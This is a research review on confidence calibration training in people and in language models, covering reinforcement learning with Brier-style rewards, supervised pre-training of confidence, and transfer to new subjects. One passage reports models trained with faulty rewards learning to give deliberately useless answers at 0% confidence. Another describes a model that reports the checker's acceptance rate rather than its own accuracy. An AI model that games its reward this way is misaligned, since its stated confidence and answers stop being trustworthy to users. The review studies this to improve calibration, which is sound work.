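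A proper reward still doesn't guarantee a good result. Tan and colleagues compared several that differ only in whether they penalise overstated or understated confidence more. In theory all of them lead to perfect calibration, but the trained models mostly erred in the direction that was penalised less. One reward that penalises overconfidence heavily also cut accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%, even though it gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly.

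The reward also depends on the checker that decides which answers are right. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of right answers, a model that is certain to be right gets the highest average reward by stating 95% confidence. In effect, the model learns to report the chance that the checker will accept its answer. For this reason, the RLCR experiments used only mathematics problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly.

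## Whether training improves self-knowledge or only lowers confidence

A calibration course can reduce overconfidence in two ways. It may make trainees better at judging which of their answers are right, or it may teach them to give lower numbers in general. On a task where people start out overconfident, a calibration score can't distinguish between the two. In the example of 100 trivia answers, subtracting 20 points from every rating removed all the miscalibration without any new insight into which answers were wrong.

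A task on which trainees start out underconfident is better for distinguishing improved self-knowledge from lowered confidence. Suppose someone gets 80% of an easy quiz right but is only 70% confident on average. If a course has taught them to judge their own answers better, their average confidence should rise toward 80%. If it has taught them to take ten points off every rating, their average confidence will fall to 60%, doubling their underconfidence. Better judgment should also improve discrimination by widening the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, which a uniform reduction leaves unchanged.

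### Two kinds of training with slides of art

Stone and Opel showed slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art history. The students gave the probability that each work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. They judged 100 slides before training and another 100 afterwards. Half of each set was easy and half was hard.

Some of the students received performance feedback. An experimenter spent a few minutes going through each student's calibration graph with them and warned them in particular about overusing extreme probabilities. Others received environmental feedback, a half-hour lecture on how to recognise each period, followed by practice slides. A control group did an unrelated task. The table gives results before and after training. Its last column is the discrimination term of the Brier score, for which higher is better.

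| | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (points) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard slides** | | | | |
| Performance feedback | 75% → 69% | 56% → 58% | 19 → 11 | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Environmental feedback | 75% → 90% | 57% → 71% | 18 → 18 | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| No feedback | 77% → 77% | 58% → 60% | 19 → 17 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| **Easy slides** | | | | |
| Performance feedback | 77% → 72% | 73% → 75% | 4 → −2 | 0.106 → 0.116 |
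| Environmental feedback | 78% → 92% | 74% → 81% | 4 → 11 | 0.109 → 0.141 |
| No feedback | 80% → 82% | 75% → 79% | 5 → 2 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

Performance feedback lowered average confidence by about 6 points on the hard slides and 4 on the easy ones, although only the hard slides called for a large reduction. On the easy slides, the students went from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Their discrimination did not improve. After training they rarely used 0% or 100%, and most of their probabilities were between 30% and 70%. The experimenter had advised them to be careful with extreme numbers, and people can follow that advice without knowing which of their answers are wrong. (The evidence for a benefit over the control group is modest. The difference in overconfidence was only just significant on the hard slides and not significant on the easy ones.)

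The lecture had nearly the opposite effect. It raised students' accuracy by 14 points on the hard slides and 7 points on the easy ones, but it raised their confidence by about 15 points on both. Overconfidence therefore stayed about the same on the hard slides and grew on the easy ones. Stone and Opel suggest that students expected to classify almost everything correctly because the lecturer presented the features of each period as fairly definite rules. They compare this with a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, in which psychologists and students became more confident in their judgments about a patient as they read more about him, but hardly more accurate.

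Stone and Opel, however, used "discrimination" in an unusual sense, to mean how well the probabilities separated later works from earlier ones rather than how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A student who always gives a 25% or 75% probability that a work is later may separate the periods well. But that student is 75% confident in every answer, so the ratings don't help identify which answers to check. The lecture's effect on discrimination is therefore evidence that students learned about art, but not that they became better at judging which of their answers were right.

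Stone and Opel note that feedback on calibration also left discrimination much as it was in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training programme and among Benson and Önkal's football forecasters. Benson and Önkal gave one group feedback specifically about its discrimination, and that group did not improve on any measure. The exception is a 1988 experiment by Sharp, Cutler and Penrod, in which feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. Stone and Opel suspect that the feedback only led people to use a greater variety of confidence levels. When there are few answers, that alone raises the discrimination term, because each level then contains so few answers that its share of right ones differs from the average by chance.

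### Intelligence analysts who started out underconfident

Kelly and Mandel ran the more informative test in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024). They studied 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who took a commercial online course from Hubbard Decision Research. The course takes three to four hours and includes six practice tests, with both outcome and performance feedback. The analysts answered questions about the populations of large cities about a week before the course and again after it, usually within a few days. Each time, they judged 20 statements true or false and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. For another 20 questions, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true figure.

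Before the course, the analysts' ranges were much too narrow. Kelly and Mandel measured the absolute gap between each analyst's confidence and accuracy. On the range questions, this gap shrank by an average of 1.05 standard deviations of the individual changes (d = 1.05), a large effect. On the true/false statements, the analysts were underconfident before the course and significantly more so afterwards (d = 0.37). A general reduction in confidence would produce both results, whereas better judgment of their own answers should have reduced the underconfidence.

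Pooling the two tasks makes the course look almost perfect, because average overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1. But that 1 is the average of two errors in opposite directions. Over the two tests combined, the analysts were 12 points underconfident on the true/false statements. Since that error grew, it must have been more than 12 points after the course. For the pooled figure to be only 1 point, the ranges must still have been more than 14 points overconfident. Kelly and Mandel do not state the separate figures in their text, but it is possible to estimate them from the averages and test statistics that they do report:

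| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| 90% ranges (estimate) | about 51 points overconfident | about 16 points overconfident |
| True/false statements (estimate) | about 10 points underconfident | about 14 points underconfident |
| Both tasks pooled (reported) | 21 points overconfident | 1 point overconfident |

The analysts' confidence on the true/false statements fell by more than their underconfidence grew, because their accuracy also fell. They got 80% of the statements right before the course and 76% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. If underconfidence grew by about 5 points, average confidence must have fallen by about 9.

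Even the improvement on the range questions doesn't require better self-knowledge. An analyst can catch more true values by making every range wider, including the ranges for cities whose populations they know well. The course encouraged this by telling people to start with extremely wide ranges, and it gave much more attention to overconfidence than to underconfidence. One of its exercises can raise confidence as well as lower it. The trainee imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and winning it on a wheel spin whose chance of success equals their stated confidence. Someone who would rather bet on the answer should raise their confidence. The analysts practised this, but their confidence in true/false answers still fell.

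Kelly and Mandel also found that analysts who improved more on one task did not improve more on the other. The correlation was −0.06 for the size of the error and −0.10 when they took its direction into account. They argue that a real gain in self-monitoring should have appeared on both tasks, since both drew on the same knowledge of cities. But 20 questions measure one person's calibration poorly, which weakens this argument. Chance alone would change the share of true/false questions an analyst answered correctly by about 13 points between the two tests, more than the average change in confidence. With that much noise, a real relationship between the two improvements would be hard to detect.

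The study had no control group, so the course may not be responsible for all of the change. But there is no obvious reason why taking a second test would by itself make people widen their ranges and also doubt their true/false answers more. A more serious limitation is that the analysts may be unusual. Mandel had previously found that Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident in their professional forecasts, perhaps because they expect criticism when a firm prediction fails. The hard–easy effect would also make anyone who gets 80% of a test right tend toward underconfidence. Either way, a course that mainly lowers confidence will help overconfident staff and harm underconfident staff, so an employer needs to test staff before sending them on it.

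### Telling right answers from wrong ones, and hard questions from easy ones

Experiments on perception test self-knowledge more directly, because researchers can collect hundreds of similar judgments from each person. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022) reports two experiments with a total of 518 adults. About half were told after every judgment whether they had been right, and the rest received no feedback. Even after seven days of training, feedback did not improve people's perception or their metacognitive sensitivity, which is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. It did improve their calibration and reduce their tendency to favour one response. Haddara and Rahnev conclude that feedback helps people change their strategy but does not make their underlying judgments more sensitive. On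 this point the finding is stronger than Stone and Opel's, because the study compared confidence in right and wrong answers and because its large samples make it less likely to have missed a substantial effect.

People who are good at judging their own answers should also be more confident on easy questions than on hard ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff measured this when they retested the people from their training programme. Each question compared two numbers, such as the populations of two cities. They classed it as easy if one number was much larger than the other, so they could sort the questions without using anyone's answers. Across everyone they tested, people got 81.4% of the easy questions right and 57.8% of the hard ones, a difference of about 24 points.

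The trained people scored 0.30 for sensitivity to difficulty, which means their confidence was only about 7 points higher on the easy questions than on the hard ones. For the untrained people, the difference was about 9 points. Training lowered people's confidence overall but did not make them respond more to difficulty.

The people who had read the research on overconfidence adjusted their confidence more for difficulty, though still not enough. Nobody had tested them before that, so they may always have been better at this. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves scored above that group's average but couldn't say how they had done it. They point out that an easy question is simply one whose answer feels certain, so people can't look up its difficulty separately and allow for it. To correct for difficulty on purpose, someone would have to think, "I'm fairly sure, but this is the kind of question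 people get wrong," and then lower their rating.

### Language models that keep giving the same few numbers

Reinforcement learning can produce a similar pattern in language models. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied three small open models before any calibration training. The models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems, and they stated high confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones.

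Wang and colleagues then trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR, which adds a Brier penalty to the reward for right answers. With RLCR and two related methods, ECE fell during training from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC also fell, from between 0.71 and 0.74 to between 0.64 and 0.68. Training brought the models' average confidence closer to their accuracy but did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

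The RLCR model's confidence also changed too little with difficulty. Its accuracy was 90.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 39.1 points lower on MinervaMath, a harder set, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7 points. Dividing the change in confidence by the change in accuracy, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did, gives a sensitivity of 0.25, close to the 0.30 of their trained participants. The comparison is rough because the model faced two different sets of problems, while the people faced hard and easy questions within one test.

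Wang and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reward or penalise the numbers that a model actually writes. Suppose the model can choose among several confidence values. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that it writes value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for writing that value, and $\bar u$ the model's average expected reward. Training then changes the model's preference for value $i$ in proportion to

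$$\pi_i\,(u_i-\bar u)$$

A value that is much better than average still receives almost no push if the model hardly ever writes it.

For example, suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right. The model writes "95%" as its confidence 98 times in 100 and "50%" the other two times. The expected Brier penalty is about 0.45 for "95%" and 0.25 for "50%", but the push toward "50%" is only $0.02\times0.198$, or about 0.004. If the model wrote each number half the time, the push would be about 0.051, nearly 13 times as large. In practice, training compares eight responses to each question, and a number that the model writes 2% of the time will be missing from about 85% of those groups.

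The argument concerns how quickly a model's stated confidence changes, and small changes can still add up over a long training run. Some of the models that Tan and colleagues trained with faulty rewards learned to state 0% confidence in deliberately useless answers, so stated confidence can move far from its original values when the reward is large enough. Wang and colleagues have shown that ordinary training runs may end before the model has learned to use the full range of confidence levels.

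### Teaching a model to use the whole scale first

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They have the model answer each training question 50 times and then set a confidence target for each answer. If $q$ is the share of the 50 answers that are right, and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the target is

$$c=\tfrac12 q+\tfrac12 z$$

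Suppose the model solves a problem in 15 of 50 attempts, so $q$ is 0.30. The target is 65% for each right answer and 15% for each wrong one. The average target is $0.3\times0.65+0.7\times0.15=0.30$, which matches the model's success rate. Using $q$ alone would give right and wrong answers the same target, and using $z$ alone would give only targets of 0% or 100%. With equal weights, every right answer has a target at least as high as any wrong answer, even when the right answer is to a hard problem and the wrong one to an easy problem.

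Without balancing, 61% of these confidence targets would be exactly 0% or 100%, because the model solves many problems either every time or never. Wang and colleagues therefore choose 349 examples for each of 100 target values. They train the model to reproduce its reasoning only from right answers, but to give confidence ratings for both right and wrong answers.

The table shows average results on eight sets of problems in mathematics, the subject used in training, and on eight sets of other questions, mostly about general knowledge.

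| | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other questions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

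CalibSFT followed by RLCR gave better calibration and discrimination than either method alone. Adding CalibSFT also improved average ECE and AUROC for the four other reinforcement-learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried, and repeat runs of RLCR and one other method gave similar results. The models also used far more of the confidence scale. On mathematics, the RLCR model's three most common confidence scores accounted for 68% of its responses, compared with 21% when CalibSFT came first.

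Sensitivity to difficulty seems to have improved too. After CalibSFT and then RLCR, the model got 90.4% of MATH-500 and 51.9% of MinervaMath right, with ECEs of 0.039 and 0.120. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so the model's average confidence must have been at least 22 points lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500. Its sensitivity was therefore at least 0.58, more than twice the 0.25 it reached with RLCR alone.

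Results on DROP, a set of reading-comprehension questions, show that ECE can be misleading on its own. After training with DCPO, the method that rewards answers and confidence separately, the model had a low ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of only 0.59. It was right 83% of the time and gave nearly all its answers similar confidence. Adding CalibSFT worsened ECE to 0.136 but improved AUROC to 0.76, so the model's confidence would better help a user decide which answers to check.

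### Does RLCR improve discrimination or not?

RLCR can improve how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which contradicts the simplest reading of Wang and colleagues' argument, that it only lowers confidence. As the table shows, their finished model had an AUROC of 0.82 on the mathematics tests, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model, although AUROC did not rise during RLCR training. The paper that introduced RLCR also reported a gain, from 0.54 to 0.69 on HotpotQA.

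One possible reason for the conflict is that the training data and the tests contained different kinds of problems. During training, Wang and colleagues discarded any problem on which the model's eight attempts were all right or all wrong. If their training curves come from the remaining problems, the model could gain little by recognising easy or impossible problems, and had to tell right attempts from wrong ones on problems of middling difficulty. The tests contained problems of every difficulty. This difference would fit the uneven gains on the tests, where AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.94 on the 2024 AIME competition but only from 0.61 to 0.62 on MinervaMath.

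In the original RLCR experiments, the model's stated confidence was hardly better than chance before training. The gain may have come mainly from the model learning to state information already available in its token probabilities. That would help users, but it would not mean that the model had become better at detecting its own errors.

### Knowledge that does not reach the number

Koriat and colleagues' explanation of poor calibration in people may therefore apply to models too. Both may already distinguish right answers from wrong ones fairly well but translate that distinction badly into numbers. Stone and Opel similarly suggest that knowledge of a subject affects how people form a judgment, while calibration skill affects how they turn that judgment into a response. Someone who learns to translate better can become well calibrated without any improvement in discrimination, which is the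 most common result in the human experiments.

People can learn a new way to translate their confidence into numbers without lowering every number. If someone's "70%" answers turn out to be right 85% of the time, a calibration graph should lead them to raise those ratings. But the right translation depends on the questions. The analysts in Kelly and Mandel's study practised on general-knowledge questions and may have learned a translation that was too cautious for the test's true/false statements about cities. The results are therefore evidence against a general gain in self-knowledge, but they don't show whether the analysts got into the habit of lowering every number or learned a translation that fitted the practice questions better than the test.

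Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found direct signs that people know more than their ratings show. On the easy questions, people in all three groups were right about 60% of the time when they gave a rating of 50%, which means a pure guess. Five of the people who had read the research rated 19% of the easy questions at 50% and got 65% of those right. Some vague knowledge evidently guided their choices even when they believed they were guessing.

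Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, looked for a similar gap inside a language model. They trained it on factual questions with a reward algebraically equivalent to RLCR's. Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, and ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of the model's errors that came with a confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. They also compared training with using a fitted formula to adjust the untrained model's confidence. In that comparison, the best formula reached an ECE of 0.166 and training reached 0.036.

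Guo and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to see what had changed inside the model. A language model processes each token through a series of layers and produces its next-token probabilities after the last one. The logit lens applies that final step to the output of an earlier layer, which shows what the model would have written if it had stopped there. They used it at the point where the model was about to write its confidence as a digit. Before training, the later layers favoured high digits whether the answer was right or wrong. After training, they favoured low digits for many of the wrong answers and more moderate digits for the right ones.

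Guo and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity at the confidence digit with and without training, and found its overall structure almost unchanged at every layer. When they instead trained the model to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning, the later layers changed considerably. They conclude that confidence training sharpened a signal the model already had, while the marker required it to develop something new.

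Guo and colleagues' evidence fits the translation explanation but doesn't establish it. The logit lens shows which digit each layer favours, but this doesn't show that the untrained model held usable information about its errors, since before training the later layers favoured high digits for right and wrong answers alike. A small change in internal activity could also carry new information without affecting the overall structure much. The change per token was largest at the confidence digit, but most of the total change was spread across the model's reasoning because it contains many more tokens. Guo and colleagues caution that these analyses do not prove the stated confidence is the true probability that an answer is right.

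Steyvers and colleagues provide stronger support. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini to state in a single number much of the information already present in its repeated answers. The translation explanation is therefore at least partly right for this model. The potential gain is also larger than it is for people, whose ratings usually distinguish right answers from wrong ones fairly well before any training.

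Wang and colleagues' explanation also does not apply to every setup, since Guo and colleagues used the same kind of reward without a preparatory stage like CalibSFT and still removed nearly all of the overconfidence. Guo and colleagues' model chose among a few digits instead of 100 percentages, and it was wrong about two-thirds of the time, so it very often received large penalties for high confidence. Both conditions should make it easier for reinforcement learning to find and reinforce lower confidence ratings.

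### Predicting another model's mistakes

A finding by Kapoor and colleagues complicates the idea that this training teaches a model to look inward. Many of the models they trained to judge answers could judge another model's answers as well as their own. A model has no access to another model's internal activity, so it must have been using information in the question and the answer.

Plenty of information available to an outside observer helps predict whether a model's answer is right. Almost any model will struggle with a question about an obscure person's birthday, and an answer that doesn't fit the question is probably wrong whoever wrote it. A teacher can similarly predict which exam questions a class will get wrong without sharing the students' thoughts. Confidence training may therefore teach a model which kinds of questions and answers tend to go wrong, instead of how to read its own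 state. The targets in CalibSFT encourage this, since half of each target depends on how often the model solves the problem, regardless of what happened in the particular attempt.

The finding does not rule out introspection. A model could use general signs of difficulty when judging other models' answers and add private information when judging its own. To test for this, researchers could give two equally capable models the same questions and answers and train each to predict which answers are right. If each model predicts its own mistakes better than the other model predicts them, it is probably using information that the other model lacks.

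The distinction would matter to a developer who later improves the model. Suppose a model has learned to express low confidence on medical questions because it got them wrong, and the developer then trains it on medicine. If that confidence depends on the model's internal state, it may rise as the model learns. If it depends on a learned rule that medical questions are hard, it will stay too low until someone repeats the calibration training.

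## Whether trained calibration transfers to new subjects and question formats

Someone who learns to doubt their answers about medicine may still be overconfident about law. Nobody can practise on every subject they will meet, so the value of calibration training depends heavily on whether it transfers.

Transfer to a new subject is different from transfer to a new format. An engineer who practises giving 80% ranges for the lengths of rivers and then gives them for the stiffness of rock is working on a new subject in the same format. A student who practises rating confidence in answers from 50% to 100% and then gives ranges for the same kind of fact is working on the same subject in a new format. When a study changes both at once and finds no transfer, it is hard to tell which change prevented it.

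Better calibration on a new subject may also be weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because simply giving lower confidence ratings helps wherever people are overconfident. Better discrimination on the new subject, meaning a better ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, is stronger evidence. So is good calibration on questions much easier or harder than the practice questions.

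### Transfer in people

After training participants in calibration, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave them other tasks that also called for probabilities. Calibration improved modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. The pattern was the same whether people had trained for 11 sessions or three, so extra practice on one kind of question apparently did not make the skill more general. *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) describes the tasks on which calibration improved as similar to the training task and the others as dissimilar. Among the Canadian intelligence analysts who practised both ranges and true/false statements, those who improved more in one format did not improve more in the other, which is another reason to doubt that calibration is a single skill.

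Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, tested transfer from general knowledge to eyewitness memory. In their second experiment, 96 students watched a film clip of about three minutes and answered 50 four-option general-knowledge questions, rating their confidence in each answer from 25% to 100%. Two days later they answered 50 questions about the clip in the same format. On the first page of the second test, one group read that they had been overconfident on the general-knowledge questions, another read that most people are overconfident, and a third read nothing about confidence.

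The two groups that read about overconfidence were 56% confident on average in their memory of the clip, compared with 69% for the third group. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 6 points, compared with 17 for the third group. But neither their calibration scores nor their discrimination improved. Overconfidence is a signed average, so it can fall just because some people become underconfident. The calibration scores were also noisy, because 50 answers spread evenly over 16 ratings leave only about three answers for each. With so few, even a perfectly calibrated person would typically be off by about 25 points at each rating.

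Reading that most people are overconfident lowered students' confidence to 58%, almost as much as reading about their own results, which lowered it to 54%. The lesson that carried over to the new subject was therefore mostly to use lower numbers. Students who read about their own results were overconfident by 2 points, compared with 10 for those who read about people in general, but that difference could be due to chance.

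Bornstein and Zickafoose also measured whether people who were overconfident about general knowledge were overconfident about eyewitness memory. The correlation was 0.34 in the first experiment and 0.17 in the second, so overconfidence in one subject accounted for at most 12% of the variation in the other. The correlations for discrimination were also low, at 0.16 and 0.24. Chance error on tests of about 50 questions makes any real relationship look weaker, but these results give little reason to expect that correcting someone in one subject will correct them in every other.

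### From general knowledge to petroleum engineering

Babadimas and colleagues kept the question format and changed only the subject. They asked 54 students and recent graduates of an Australian petroleum school for 80% ranges on 30 general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses. They then emailed 25 of them a calibration graph, a plot of their own ranges against the true answers, and advice that included giving wider ranges. Finally, everyone answered 20 more general-knowledge questions and 20 about petroleum engineering, such as how much stiffer one kind of rock is than another.

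Before training, 42% of the trained group's ranges contained the true value. After training, 59% did for general knowledge, still well short of 80%, and 50% did for petroleum engineering. Compared with their own first test, the trained students seem to have carried about half of their improvement over to their field. But the comparison with untrained students shows no transfer, because about half of the untrained students' ranges contained the true value on every test, including the petroleum questions.

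Babadimas and colleagues conclude only that any transfer was incomplete. The comparison with untrained students is safer because the trained group started slightly lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and a group that scores low by chance will usually do better next time without any help. But the experimenters moved two students who failed a quiz about the feedback into the untrained group, which makes the groups a little less comparable, and a study of 54 people could easily miss an effect half as large as the one on general knowledge.

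More than half of the participants had taken a course that taught calibration. They were about as overconfident as the other participants and improved about as much after the feedback. Babadimas and colleagues suspect that these students had not practised regularly since the course. But nobody tested them before and after the course, so it may never have improved their ranges.

### From a generic app to real forecasts

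More encouragingly, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that their app's generic calibration training reduced students' overconfidence about college football and improved their Brier scores. The training involved no teacher or written lessons. The effect was modest, so the researchers call the study a proof of concept.

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* found that training also reduced overconfidence in a three-year tournament in which thousands of people forecast hundreds of world events that no course could have covered one by one. But the forecasters were only about 3 points overconfident to begin with, and training and teamwork together reduced that to 1 point. The result shows that training can help a little across a wide range of questions, but it doesn't show how well training would correct the much larger errors people make when they give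 ranges.

### A dispute over training in perception

The studies so far give little sign that better discrimination transfers, although Carpenter and colleagues (2019) reported that it does in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*. Over eight sessions, 61 people judged images and rated their confidence. One group received feedback on their confidence ratings, and the other only on whether their judgments were right. The first group's ratings improved, both on a kind of image they had not practised and on a memory test. Part of the improvement was in metacognitive efficiency, which measures how well confidence separates right from wrong judgments, adjusted for the task's difficulty.

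In *Metacognitive Improvement: Disentangling Adaptive Training From Experimental Confounds*, Rouy and colleagues (2022) identified two problems with this experiment. The first session carried no reward but later ones did, so people may simply have started trying harder. The instructions for the confidence scale also did not match how the experimenters paid for ratings, so people may have learned which ratings paid best. Rouy and colleagues ran a similar experiment without either problem and found moderate evidence that training did not improve metacognition even on the practised task.

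The new experiment was not an exact copy of the 2019 one, and its moderate evidence doesn't settle the question. But its result agrees with Haddara and Rahnev's larger study, in which seven days of feedback improved calibration and left discrimination unchanged. If training does not improve discrimination on the practised task, there is no gain to transfer, and the apparent transfer in 2019 probably had another cause.

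### Why people may not use what they learned

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff thought their participants had failed to connect the new tasks with the one they had practised. Babadimas and colleagues suggest the same cause for their own results and link it to research on analogies. In experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, students read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They were then asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Many students missed the connection until an experimenter hinted that the story might help.

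Psychologists call this recognition failure: people don't realise that what they learned applies to a new problem because the problem looks different. A petroleum student may think of general-knowledge questions as guesswork that calls for wide ranges, and of questions about rock as part of the job. Experience in a field may also lead people to think about its questions differently, so they don't recall advice about quizzes.

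If training fails to transfer because people don't recognize that it applies, a reminder should help. Babadimas and colleagues propose telling participants to apply their training to the second subject, but they did not test this. In Bornstein and Zickafoose's experiment, students read about overconfidence on the first page of the eyewitness test, which is close to a reminder. Their confidence fell by 13 points in the new subject, which fits the explanation. But the two experiments differ in so many other ways that this is only weak evidence that reminders work.

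Transfer may also be poor because people apply what they learned, but it is the wrong correction for the new questions. The analysts became less confident about true/false statements even though they were already underconfident about them. A reminder would not help in such a case and could make calibration worse. An experimenter could distinguish this explanation from a failure to apply the training by measuring confidence as well as calibration. If trained people give the same confidence ratings or ranges as untrained people on the new task, they didn't apply the training. If their ratings or ranges have changed but their calibration is no better, they applied a correction that was wrong for the task.

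Research on analogies also suggests that practice should be varied. People who see two or three different problems with the same solution are more likely to notice what the problems have in common, and so to recognise another problem of the same kind. Adams and Adams (1961) trained people on several different tasks and found that their calibration also improved on a new task, though by less than on the trained ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants, who practised a single task, improved on only some new tasks. This comparison mildly favours varied practice, but no experiment described here compared varied and uniform practice of the same length.

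### Language models on unfamiliar subjects

Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned models on all three of their training sets combined (college-level questions, grade-school mathematics and trivia), then tested transfer on three other datasets. TruthfulQA pairs a true statement with a common misconception, MetaMedQA describes medical cases, and LegalBench tests legal reasoning. The table gives results before and after training.

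| | GPT-4.1-mini: share right before | ECE | AUROC | Llama 3.1 70B: share right before | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 81% | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 81% | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 |
| MetaMedQA | 69% | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 62% | 0.27 → 0.09 | 0.54 → 0.71 |
| LegalBench | 58% | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 | 56% | 0.34 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.64 |

On unfamiliar question sets, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose by 0.05 on average and its ECE fell by 0.03, compared with improvements of 0.17 and 0.57 on the subjects used in training. Discrimination improved a little on every unfamiliar set, but calibration worsened on TruthfulQA for both models.

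The most likely reason is that TruthfulQA was much easier than the training questions. On test sets drawn from the same filtered data as the training questions, GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer was right 31% of the time for college-level questions, 23% for mathematics and 56% for trivia. If the training questions were equally hard, the average confidence target was about 32%. A model trained on such low targets will probably give numbers that are too low on questions it gets right about 80% of the time. The untrained model tended to give 85% or 95%, which happened to suit TruthfulQA.

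Steyvers and colleagues also trained separate models on each of the three original subjects and tested them on the other two. The table averages the results over the three subjects.

| | GPT-4.1-mini: ECE | AUROC | Llama 3.1 70B: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Trained on the same subject | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Trained on one other subject | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

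Training on a different subject gave GPT-4.1-mini about 80% of the ECE improvement it got from training on the same subject, but only about 30% of the AUROC improvement. For Llama, the shares were about half and a quarter. The untrained models were badly overconfident on all three subjects, so stating lower confidence helped on each of them, but knowing which answers to doubt was more specific to the subject. Training also reduced accuracy in one case, with GPT-4.1-mini falling from 21% to 6% in mathematics after training on trivia.

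### RLCR outside its training subject

Calibration learned through reinforcement learning with a Brier penalty transfers in a similar way. *Beyond Binary Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with this method (RLCR) and then tested it on six other sets of questions. ECE rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to an average of 0.21 on the other sets, but that was still better than 0.46 for the model rewarded only for correct answers (RLVR) and 0.40 for the untrained model. Discrimination on the other sets was also better, with an average AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.50 for the RLVR model and 0.54 for the untrained model.

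| Test set | Share right after RLCR | ECE, untrained | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 41.5% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
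| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

RLCR did best on questions of medium difficulty, but on CommonsenseQA it was much worse calibrated than either of the other models. The RLVR model looks well calibrated there only because the questions are easy and its confidence is almost always close to 100%. The RLCR model's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.50.

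The RLCR model's confidence varied far too little between question sets. Judging by its accuracy and ECE, its average confidence was at most 46% on SimpleQA and at least 61% on CommonsenseQA. If the calibration errors on each set were mostly in one direction, as seems likely, average confidence rose by only about 15 points while accuracy rose by 79. This gives a sensitivity to difficulty of about 0.2, lower than the 0.30 of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trained participants. Although the model was well calibrated on HotpotQA, it had not learned how much its accuracy could vary between subjects.

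*Beyond Binary Rewards* suggests three reasons why RLCR might transfer better than a separate model trained to judge the answers. The separate model had an average ECE of 0.24 or more on the six sets. First, RLCR has the model write about its uncertainty before giving a number. Second, the model's accuracy changes throughout training, so its confidence has to keep adapting. Third, a model that rates its own answers can use the internal information that produced them. The researchers tested only the first reason. Without the written analysis, RLCR's average ECE was 0.26 instead of 0.21, while the RLVR model with the analysis still had an ECE of 0.39, so most of the transferred gain came from the reward.

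The result also holds for other models. On the same six sets, OLMo-2-7B had an average ECE of 0.20 after RLCR, compared with 0.48 after RLVR. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 0.17 and 0.29. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B was better calibrated on the unfamiliar sets than on HotpotQA, where its ECE was 0.23, so a change of subject does not always make calibration worse.

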